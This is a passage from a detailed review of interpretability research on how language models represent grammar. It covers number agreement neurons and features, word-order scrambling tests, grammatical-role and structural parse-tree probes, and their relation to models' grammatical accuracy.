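| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

It also worked for new nouns and new verbs. But adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut its sufficiency to 42%, although the model itself handled these sentences well. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons nearest the output work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, other parts of the model must handle agreement after an adverb, and the model doesn't have one small mechanism that applies the rule everywhere.

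### Plural features that do nothing

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for grammatical number with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a short list of active features chosen from thousands. To remove the plural from "the dogs in the park", they gave a feature on "dogs" the value it has on "dog", and to add the plural they did the reverse. They then calculated how much of the difference in verb preference between the singular and plural sentences this change accounted for, which is essentially the sufficiency calculation again. They combined hundreds of verbs to measure preference.

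The table shows the strongest plural feature in each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which tokens enter the first layer. The first figure is the effect of removing the plural and the second the effect of adding it, where 1 would be the whole difference:

| Verb to predict | Pythia-70m | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a prepositional phrase | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
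| After a relative clause | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| Inside a relative clause | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Removing the plural works much better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but adding it works better in Llama. Features for singular nouns were rare and weak. An exhaustive search of the embedding features in all three models found only one singular feature that mattered, in Llama, with a strength of 0.32 in each direction on one type of sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat the singular as the default. Sparse autoencoders are built to avoid negative values, which might exaggerate this asymmetry, but the ten plural neurons in pythia-1b support the same conclusion.

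They also found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m affect the verb. A linear probe for number could score well by relying on any of these features, including ones the model appears not to use. But some features may duplicate one another, in which case changing one copy would have little effect even if the model uses it.

An effect on the verb doesn't prove that the model uses a feature either. When Solinsky and Pakhomov raised one feature in Pythia-70m at the end of sentence openings like "The man that the dog sees", plural verbs became much more likely. But without the intervention, the feature's value there depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, and the next verb has to agree with "man". So Pythia-70m doesn't use this feature for that kind of agreement. Researchers who intervene on a feature therefore also need to check what values it takes without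 the intervention.

### One number axis in six models

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, February 2026) reported a single axis for grammatical number in each of six models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The method finds directions along which the hidden states vary and along which changes affect the model's choice between singular verbs ("is" or "was") and plural ones ("are" or "were"). In every model, one direction in a late layer stood out. It was close to the difference between the average hidden states for plural and singular subjects (a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), so a mass-mean probe for number would have found nearly the same axis.

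Schiffman kept only this axis in the last token's hidden state, removed it, or reversed it. The AUC here is the chance that a beginning with a plural subject favours plural verbs more strongly than one with a singular subject:

| Model | Unchanged | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
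| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Schiffman also calls the axis sufficient, but the test for this is stricter than swapping a part between two sentences, because it discards everything in the hidden state except the axis.

Removing number lowered the AUC to between 0.10 and 0.24, well below the expected value of about 0.5. This is probably because these prompts always pair the subject with an attractor of the opposite number, so once the subject's number is gone, any remaining trace of the attractor's number favors the wrong verb. The pairing could also explain why keeping only the axis works better than leaving the model unchanged. From these prompts alone, one can't tell an axis for the subject's number from one for the attractor's number reversed.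 Probes trained only on attractors have the same problem. Schiffman ran controls in which the two numbers varied independently, and the axis was still necessary and sufficient.

Reversing the axis also changed the text the models wrote. GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal", and LLaMA-3.1 wrote that "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". Schiffman made each intervention just strong enough to reverse the preference between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were", so those verbs were expected to change. The change from "has" to "have" is more informative, because the method never used those words to find the axis or set the strength.

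However, the axis comes from very late in each model (layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and the last layer in GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2), where it may represent the form of the upcoming verb more than the number of the subject. Yao and colleagues' changes to neurons at the subject itself are better evidence that the subject's number controls the verb.

### Which noun did the number come from?

If a model always copied the number of the first noun, reversing the number on "key" in "the key to the cabinets" would reverse the verb every time, and necessity and sufficiency could both reach 100%. Interventions, unlike a probe's accuracy, can show that the number on a particular token controls the verb. But they don't show how the model picked that token, so the choice of test sentences matters as much as it does for a probe.

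The subject is the first noun in all five sentence types in Yao and colleagues' table and in Hao and Linzen's examples. Schiffman added ungrammatical prompts such as "There key near the boxes" to stop the models from relying on position, but "key" is still the first noun. Yao and colleagues also tried openings such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where the core's sufficiency was 85%. This rules out copying the number of the first noun in the sentence, but the model could still be copying the number of the first noun after the comma.

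A stronger test would change the number on each noun in turn and check that only that noun's verb responds. Solinsky and Pakhomov came close to this with verbs inside relative clauses. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", and Pythia-70m can take the number directly from that noun. But when the main subject is plural, like "lawyers", the model also copies a feature from it onto every token of the relative clause. This feature favours plural verbs, so it interferes when the verb should be singular. Removing it from the last token removed much of the interference. In this small model, at least, the main subject's number also influences a verb that belongs to a different noun.

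## What would show that a model treats word order as grammar?

In English, word order shows which noun is a verb's subject and which is its object. The simplest test of whether a model relies on that order is to scramble the test sentences and check whether its answers change. On many tasks the answers hardly change, which some researchers have taken as evidence that the models don't use syntax.

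### Scrambled sentences, unchanged answers

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa and other models on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They then made 100 scrambled versions of each test pair, with no word in its original place.

RoBERTa got 90.6% of the intact pairs right. For 98.7% of the pairs, it got at least one of 100 scrambled versions right, but this means little because a system guessing among the three answers would almost certainly do so too. A more useful figure is that, for the pairs it got right when intact, RoBERTa also got 70.7% of the scrambled versions right. Guessing would give about 33%, and ignoring word order completely would give 100%.

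Two experts on the task got 58% and 38% of a sample of scrambled pairs right. The sample contained only pairs that RoBERTa had got right, so comparing their scores with RoBERTa's is unfair to them.

Sinha and colleagues argued that a model that knows syntax must at least be sensitive to word order, and concluded that the models of the time did not know syntax in a fully systematic, humanlike way. But the words alone are often enough to work out the answer. In one of their examples, the first sentence says that some people "weren't operating at the level of metaphor" and the second says that they were. The "n't" suggests a contradiction whatever order the words are in, so someone with a perfect command of English grammar might give the same answer to the scrambled version.

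Another of their experiments shows that RoBERTa could react to scrambling when trained to. They trained it to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled sentence pairs while still answering intact ones. The share of pairs with at least one correctly answered scrambled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on intact pairs did not fall. RoBERTa could have learned to spot odd word pairs, so this isn't evidence of syntax either.

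Current models also keep many of their answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survives a change to the input:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-c}{s_{\text{intact}}-c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. With shuffled words, four open-weight models kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and at most 27% on ANLI. Annotators wrote the second sentence of each ANLI pair to fool strong models, which left fewer cues in the words. On MNLI, a simple classifier given only the second sentence of each pair gets 54.3% right. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words, the two OLMo 3 models lost 7 to 10 fewer points on the items this classifier gets right than on the rest. How much shuffling lowers a model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

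Sometimes a model needs little more than the words themselves, in any order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning about competition mathematics problems and asked for the answers. The models retained 62% to 90% accuracy when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but accuracy was below 3% when random words replaced them. The reasoning probably often states the answer, and a number is easy to find among shuffled words.

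### How much does the order add?

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how much a sentence's words reveal about their order. They trained a model to restore scrambled sentences and compared two probabilities:

$$\text{pmi}(s;t)=\log_2\frac{q(s\mid t)}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability a language model gives to the sentence $s$, and $q(s\mid t)$ is the probability the restoring model gives to it given the scrambled version $t$. A high value means that the scrambled words give a lot of information about the original sentence, so the order adds little. If the words fit two orders equally well, $q$ can be at most about 1/2, and at least one bit of information can come only from the order.

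The restoring model restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", in which only Sam can do the throwing, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", in which either man could win.

They then scrambled RoBERTa's input on seven language tasks, using only items it had answered correctly. Its answers were more likely to stay the same when the words gave more information about their original order. The effect varied by task. On film review sentiment, its answers almost always stayed the same. On one inference task, they were close to random when the words gave little information about the order. The average effect across tasks is uncertain, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67 that just includes zero.

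A good test sentence can be reordered into another grammatical sentence with a different meaning. For example, the restoring model mistakenly turned a question about what would happen to India if Donald Trump became president of the US into one about what would happen to the US if he became president of India.

### When the onion chops the chef

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) tested probes on sentences in which word meaning suggests the wrong grammatical role. Each probe uses a noun's hidden state to classify the noun as the subject or object of its verb. They trained one probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2 on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary text. The probes are small neural networks with 64 hidden units, so their results don't show that a linear probe would succeed.

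Most nouns appear in the role their meaning suggests, as in "The chef chopped the onion". To find the exceptions, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained another probe on the models' word vectors, which contain no context or position. They counted a noun's role as expected if this probe predicted it correctly and as unexpected if it did not. In "The onion made the chef cry", both nouns have unexpected roles.

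They report the layer results as curves, which for BERT look like this:

| Stage | Nouns in expected roles | Nouns in unexpected roles |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | right by definition | wrong by definition |
| First half of the layers | accurate from the start | poor at first, then gradually better |
| Later layers | accurate | accurate |

An average over all nouns would hide the improvement, because expected roles are much more common. Part of the rise from the first row is due to the definition, since hidden states with no information about roles would also raise accuracy from zero to about 50%. Accuracy well above 50% requires information from the context.

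That information could still come from the other words in the sentence rather than from word order. So Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object, as in "The onion chopped the chef", and tested the same probes without retraining them. They only swapped pairs of nouns that were both singular or both plural. In the higher layers, the probes labelled the nouns accurately in the original and the swapped sentences.

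Some of the swapped sentences are poor test items. "A hand raises her girl" works as intended, but "When the inches become a few plants tall" doesn't, because "inches" was part of a measurement in the original, not an object.

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) suggests that the result may reflect animacy, meaning whether a noun refers to a living being, or other properties of the words. This is a fair concern about the first experiment, but less so about the swap. An onion is inanimate in both sentences, so animacy cannot explain why the probe classifies it as an object in one and a subject in the other.

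### Is it only early versus late?

Subjects usually come before objects in English, so a probe might use a noun's rough position in the sentence. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, and trained and tested new probes on them. This scrambling preserves each word's rough position. "The chef chopped the onion" has 31 possible orders within this limit, including the original, and "chef" comes before "onion" in 28 of them.

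The new probes did no better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles. If rough position had been enough for the original probes, it should have been enough for the new ones too. They still did well on nouns in expected roles, because scrambling leaves word meaning intact.

The control does not rule out every cue based on position. Moving words by two places also breaks up sequences such as "onion chopped", so the original probes could have used the rule that a noun directly before a verb is its subject. That rule reflects English word order, but it fails for "the chef by the window chopped the onion", where "window" is directly before the verb but "chef" is the subject.

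The results for GPT-2 were similar but need a different interpretation. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its hidden state for "onion" is the same in every sentence that begins "The onion". If a probe labels that noun as a subject, the label can't depend on the verb or object that follows. The probe may simply be detecting that no verb has appeared yet.

A wider range of sentence types would make such rules less useful. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used 12 types, including passives and sentences like "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". For each type, they made a second version with the man and woman swapped. They trained linear classifiers on ten of the types to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested them on the other two.

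Accuracy with the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon was mostly below 60% (chance is 50%). The best layer was in GPT-2, and its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which types were in the test. A classifier that used the attention weights of a single head in BERT reached 79%, so BERT computes something about who did what.

This task is harder than labelling one noun because the classifiers read one token for the whole sentence and had to judge whether two sentences matched. Linear classifiers can be bad at judging a match, for the reason given earlier about subject and verb number, so the low scores may understate what the hidden states contain.

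### Rearranging "room to room"

Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, tested word order in a much smaller pattern, the English construction in "day to day" and "face to face". They trained a linear probe to distinguish this construction from ordinary sequences that look the same, such as "sticking plastic to plastic", using BERT's hidden state for "to". No noun appeared in both the training and the test sentences.

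The probe was more than 90% accurate by layer 5. A classifier that received only a fixed vector for the noun scored about 68%, and a control with random labels for each noun scored about 50%. Scivetti and Schneider then rearranged the construction in four ways and applied the same probe without retraining it. The right answer was now always that the construction was absent:

| Original: "Go room to room" | Keeps all the words? | Where the probe began to reject it reliably |
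|---|---|---|
| Go to room room | yes | layers 7–8 |
| Go to room | no | layers 7–8 |
| Go room room to | yes | layer 4 |
| Go room to | no | layer 4 |

In layers 1 to 3, the probe often accepted the rearranged versions as the real construction. It did best on all four at layer 9. By the later layers, it rejected the first two at least as well as the last two. With only ten training examples per class, it was much worse at rejecting the last two.

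Scivetti and Schneider suggest that in the early layers, "to" draws mostly on the next word. This would explain the difference, because "to" still comes before "room" in the first two versions.

The probe was trained only on intact sentences, so it could not have learned the traces of scrambling. This is an advantage over bigram shift, where half the training sentences contain a swap. But the correct answer is the same for every rearranged sentence, so a probe that rejected anything unfamiliar would also do well. Adding rearrangements that keep the construction, such as "Day to day, things change" for "Things change day to day", would test whether the probe does this.

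### The same words in two orders

To show that a model treats word order as grammar, a test should use the same words in two orders, with a label that depends only on the grammatical relation. Where possible, neighboring words should form ordinary sequences in both orders. One of the swaps made by Papadimitriou and colleagues comes close by accident. It turns "His art perfectly combines painting and Chinese calligraphy" into "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy", which sounds about as natural.

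Labels based on plausibility are less suitable. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on the verb's hidden state to distinguish the plausible "which customer the waitress served" from the implausible "which waitress the customer served". Accuracy was only slightly above chance for GPT-2 small, about 70% for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and 80% to 90% for RoBERTa-large at its best. Both versions use the same words, and both nouns refer to people, but "waitress served" is probably a more common word pair than "customer served", so a probe could do well without using information about who served whom.

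The probes did best when the words themselves differed. They were almost perfect at distinguishing "The hearty meal was devoured" from "The hearty meal was devouring", because in that set "-ed" always marked the plausible version and "-ing" the implausible one.

Relative clauses allow a closer match. Take "the author who saved the lawyer" and "the author who the lawyer saved". They contain the same six words, "author" comes first in both, and either person could plausibly save the other. Yet the author does the saving in the first and not in the second. A probe that reads "author" can't use its position or the words next to it, since these are the same in both. (This works only for a model that reads in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the probe has to read a later token.)

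The probe should also learn its labels from simpler sentences, such as "The author saved the lawyer". If its training data included these relative clauses, it could learn that "who saved" goes with one label and "who the" with the other.

The same principle can repair the bigram-shift task, because "you are" is wrong in a direct question but right when the question is inside a statement:

| Opening | "are you doing" | "you are doing" |
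|---|---|---|
| What … | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| I wonder what … | ungrammatical | grammatical |

Every word pair in these four sentences appears once in a grammatical sentence and once in an ungrammatical one. A classifier that adds up evidence from word pairs therefore can't beat chance. Three consecutive words are still enough to reveal the error, because "wonder what are" occurs only in an ungrammatical sentence. Adding "on earth" after "what" in all four sentences raises the number of words needed to five.

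## Do probes for parse trees read syntax or word meaning?

Probes for grammatical roles label one noun at a time. A structural probe is trained to recover a sentence's whole dependency tree, which links each word to the one it depends on. But linked words also tend to be related in meaning, as "dogs" and "bark" are in "dogs bark". A probe that finds most of the links might therefore be using syntax, word meaning or both.

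### Trees as distances

In "Dogs that cats fear bark", the dogs do the barking and the cats fear them. The tree has four links: "dogs" with "bark", "dogs" with "fear", "cats" with "fear" and "that" with "fear". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

| | Dogs | that | cats | fear | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| that | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
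| cats | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| fear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| bark | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map $B$ that turns hidden states into points spaced like this. For words with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, the predicted tree distance is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these predictions close to the true tree distances $d_T$ in a large set of parsed sentences:

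$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences, which have more word pairs, from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and the example shows a possible reason. "Dogs", "that" and "cats" are each 1 away from "fear" and 2 away from one another. With ordinary distances, "fear" would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances work if each link in the tree is perpendicular to all the others. The path from "cats" to "bark" then has three perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

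To get a tree from the predicted distances, the researchers connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. They grade it by its attachment score, the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction and type. Joining each word in the example to the next one gets only "cats fear" right, for a score of 25%. These are some of the scores on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank:

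| Input to the probe | Attachment score |
|---|---|
| No probe, each word joined to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context or position | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after an untrained network layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The trained models beat the untrained layer by 17 to 23 points, and $B$ needed only 64 to 128 dimensions for nearly all of this gain. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the models' vector geometry contains entire syntax trees.

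The baselines show that the probe needs more than word order or isolated words, but not that it needs syntax, because a trained model has also learned which words go together in meaning. "Cats that dogs fear bark" has the same tree as "Dogs that cats fear bark". A probe that relied partly on meaning might still link "dogs" to "bark" in the first sentence, where the subject is "cats". If its other three links were right, it would score 75% despite that error.

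### Trees for invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to stop probes from using word meaning. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of a treebank of web text with invented words that look like English and have regular endings. Each invented word matched the grammatical features of the word it replaced, such as whether it was plural. In one sentence, "povicated" replaced "enjoyed" and "briticists" replaced "presentations". Function words stayed the same, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and each new sentence kept the original's parse tree.

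They trained two probes on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both kinds of sentence. The structural probe and the perceptron probe both learn a linear map, but the structural probe is trained to predict the distances between all pairs of words, while the perceptron probe is trained to predict the links of the final tree.

The perceptron probe's attachment scores fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with word positions. For the structural probe, the researchers measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over the best simple baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly worse than joining each word to the next (0.584).

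The 53% looks dramatic partly because the lead was small to begin with. The baseline ignores the words and gives every sentence of a certain length the same tree, made from the links that were most common at that length in the training data. It still comes within 0.078 of BERT on normal sentences, which is at least as worrying as the drop. It does this well because trees whose links have no direction or label have few possible shapes. Five words allow only $5^3=125$ of them, and some are much more common than others. With directions and the treebank's 36 types of link, there would be over a billion.

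Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that the probes rely partly on meaning, so the probes' scores shouldn't count as evidence about syntax. They didn't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. They thought a fair test of the models would also train the probes on invented words, but they didn't have enough of these words.

### Were the sentences simply too strange?

The models had also never seen these words. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so its hidden states for "povicated" may be unusual for reasons that have little to do with missing meaning. Chervenak raises this objection in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* and tests it by making nonsense from real words. For example, "The company is being acquired" could become "The freezer is being adjourned". Each replacement had the same detailed grammatical category as the original word, and the replacements rarely occurred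 together in a sentence. Chervenak discarded any altered sentence if an automatic parser gave it a different tree from the original.

The structural probe on BERT recovered 76.4% of the links in the original sentences and 52.4% in the nonsense versions. On 68 sentences that two human raters agreed had kept their structure, its score fell from 78.2% to 56.6%. Unfamiliar words therefore can't be the whole explanation. (The drop is larger than in the invented-word test, but the attachment scores there came from the perceptron probe and a different treebank, so the sizes aren't comparable.)

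Still, real words in absurd combinations are also unlike most of what BERT and the probe saw in training. Chervenak found that the probe got worse at identifying links between two content words than links between a content word and a function word, as we would expect if meaning had been helping. But it also got worse at linking nouns to their articles, where meaning should hardly matter. In one nonsense sentence, it linked "a" to the "$14" before it instead of the noun after it. These errors on articles look more like general disruption than the loss of help from meaning.

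Expecting equal scores is also a problem because sometimes only meaning determines the tree. In "She ate the pasta with a fork", the fork goes with the eating, but in "She ate the pasta with a sauce", the sauce goes with the pasta. If invented words replace "ate", "pasta" and "fork", both trees become possible, but only the original one counts as correct, so even a system with perfect knowledge of English syntax would lose points. The 15.4-point drop therefore probably overstates how much the probes relied on meaning. Researchers could estimate by how much by giving the same sentences to people, or to a parser trained without content words.

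### Nearby words and distant ones

A tree probe can also use shortcuts other than word meaning. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined what makes these probes miss a link. They used hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large to train the structural probe and an extension of it, the polar probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link.

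On ordinary web text, the probes' accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart and as they got deeper in the tree (more links from its root). At a depth of ten, the probes did about as well as using distances between the raw hidden states without a probe. The words' predictability, measured by their surprisal, made little difference.

Distance, depth and surprisal are related in ordinary text, so the researchers generated 80,000 sentences to separate them. These are the main types:

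| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Relative clauses inside one another | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Clauses following one another | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |
| Adverbs as filler | The mouse quickly and silently moves |

The filler sentences increase the distance between subject and verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words cut the probes' accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In the nested relative clauses, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest in the tree but also next to each other. The probes found that link more often than the outer ones, apparently because distance mattered more than depth.

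With just one prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it was wrong more often than right. BERT, which reads in both directions, did somewhat better. The probe made more errors when both nouns had the same number, presumably because the verb's form then didn't show which was the subject. It also made more errors when the verb's form was ungrammatical.

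These results are much less encouraging than an early demonstration in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the original paper. The post showed four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together in all four, though it got other links wrong. Making the verb plural changed little. The post left a comprehensive test for later work.

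Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that because surprisal hardly matters, the probes should cope better with nonsense than with long or deep links. The two nonsense experiments make this doubtful. A surprising word can still fit its neighbours. Few people would predict the last word of "The chef chopped the mango", but it goes with "chopped". Ordinary text contains few sentences in which none of the content words belong together. In the generated sentences, most nouns are people or animals that could equally well perform the action, so meaning offers little help and the probes' preference for nearby words becomes obvious.

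That preference may come from the probe's training rather than the language model. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so a probe can do well by favouring short links. Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend also training probes on controlled sentences.

Vigneaux and colleagues provide evidence that both distance and vocabulary affect the structural probe's accuracy. They measured its accuracy on BERT separately for 42 types of link and tried to predict it from three properties: the average log distance between the linked words, how much that distance varied, and how diverse the head words were (the head is the word the other depends on). Their measure of diversity treated words with similar vectors as partly the same. Together, the three properties explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between link types. Accuracy was about 17 points lower when the typical distance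 doubled, and about 8 points lower for each additional bit of diversity.

The same pattern appeared in four other models. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a sign of limited abstraction, since a fully abstract representation of "object of" would work equally well for any verb. But scattered heads also make the task harder for a single linear map, so part of the limit may come from the probe.

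### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If tree probes measure a model's knowledge of syntax, models with higher attachment scores should make fewer grammatical errors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, which Manning co-wrote six years after introducing the structural probe, tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a structural probe, a variant that can only rotate and rescale the hidden states, and a head-word probe that predicts which word each word depends on. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's initial vector from its later hidden states. They then compared the probes' scores on BLiMP's grammatical sentences with the models' accuracy on its minimal pairs.

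None of the three relations was statistically significant. The slope is the expected gain in BLiMP accuracy for each point of attachment score. The correlations and intervals follow from the published regression results, treating the 32 models as independent:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.57 |
| Rotate and rescale | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
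| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.00 | −0.35 to 0.35 |

BLiMP groups its pairs into 13 phenomena, and the researchers tested each one separately. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant relation only for anaphor agreement ("The girl saw herself" against "The girl saw themselves"), and only with the structural probe and its variant, not with the head-word probe. Subject-verb agreement showed no such relation, even though it seems to depend much more directly on the tree.

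The researchers suspect that the anaphor result is spurious, because a probe unrelated to trees produced a similar result. This control probe predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Its scores were significantly related to the models' accuracy on irregular forms, such as "broke" and "broken", and explained about 30% of the variation between models. The two tree probes explained 27% and 36% of the variation on anaphors. But the control probe did not predict accuracy on anaphors, and the tree probes' relation to that accuracy remained significant when the control was added to the regression. The control therefore shows that an isolated relation of this size can appear without syntax, but it does not establish that the anaphor result is spurious.

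### Finding the subject and choosing the verb

A probe's average score over a whole tree can hide whether it found the link that matters, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". The researchers checked whether the structural probe found this link and whether the model preferred the sentence to the version with "aggravates". They did this for two difficult sets of agreement pairs and two sets of questions with a missing object. For most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases on three of the four sets.

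This percentage doesn't rule out a relation, because it also depends on how often the model and the probe each succeed. Suppose the model chooses the right verb in 90% of the pairs and the probe finds the link in 50%. If the model is right every time the probe is, both are right in 50% of cases and both are wrong in 10%, so they match in 60%. That is the strongest relation these success rates allow, and the lowest possible match rate is 40%. Comparing the model's accuracy when the probe finds the link with its accuracy when the probe doesn't would be more useful.

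The paper does make a similar comparison with whole trees. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, the researchers tested whether attachment scores were higher for the pairs a model got right than for those it got wrong. The difference was significant for at least five of the 32 models in only 8 sets. This is better evidence than the match rates are that the probe's success on a sentence is a poor predictor of the model's choice.

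### What can 32 models rule out?

The interval for the structural probe runs from slightly below zero to 0.57, so the data fit both no relation and a fairly strong one. With 32 independent models, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance less than half the time. The models here include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5, so they aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The null result is stronger for the head-word probe, but a correlation of 0.3 remains possible there too.

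Even if the true correlation were zero, the models could still represent syntax trees. If all 32 represented trees equally well, their probe scores would differ for other reasons, such as how well a linear map fits their hidden states. The models could also be using the trees, but differ mainly in what they do with the same information.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a large gap of this kind with a simpler probe that only has to choose between two nouns. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is supposed to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for 95.8% of sentences of the "told" type but only 58.3% of the "promised" type. A linear probe on its hidden states identified the right person every time for both types. The test had only 24 sentences of each type, across English, Chinese and German, and the probe's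 score is the best from many layers and combinations of words, so 100% is optimistic. The model may also have struggled with choosing a paraphrase rather than with the grammar.

The null result does undermine the use of attachment scores to rank models by their grammar. Even if the slope of 0.133 were exact, an attachment score 10 points higher would predict a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher. Running BLiMP is also easier than training a tree probe.

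## Does a probe trained on damaged sentences recognise real grammatical errors?

A probe can learn directly from sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, without parse trees. Ungrammatical sentences are hard to find in large numbers, because published text contains few errors and linguists' examples take a lot of work to collect. Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, used real mistakes. They took essays by learners of English, corrected every error except wrong subject-verb agreement, and trained linear probes on 1,936 of the sentences to find the wrong verb. They did the same with samples of that size from Wikipedia's edit history, and tested all the probes on constructed agreement sentences.

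They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe flags most of the wrong verbs and little else. On BERT, the probe scored 0.89 after training on learners' essays but 0.73 after training on Wikipedia edits. On GPT-2, the scores were 0.45 and 0.48, barely above the 0.43 from flagging every verb. So training on real errors doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on other sentences.

Artificially damaged sentences can be generated in unlimited numbers, but they look nothing like the errors people make. Wang and colleagues, who shuffled sentences such as "Have you been reading Spencer?", make the strongest case that a probe can still learn about grammar from them.

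### From damage to grammar

The damaged sentences come from 50,000 sentences in newspaper text and Project Gutenberg books. A third had one to five random words inserted, so "They had to do it" became "They had to Krenz do it". Another third had one to five words deleted, so "They allowed this country to be credible" became "They allowed to be credible". The rest had five neighbouring tokens shuffled. Insertion adds three words on average and deletion removes about as many, so a linear probe can gain little from sentence length.

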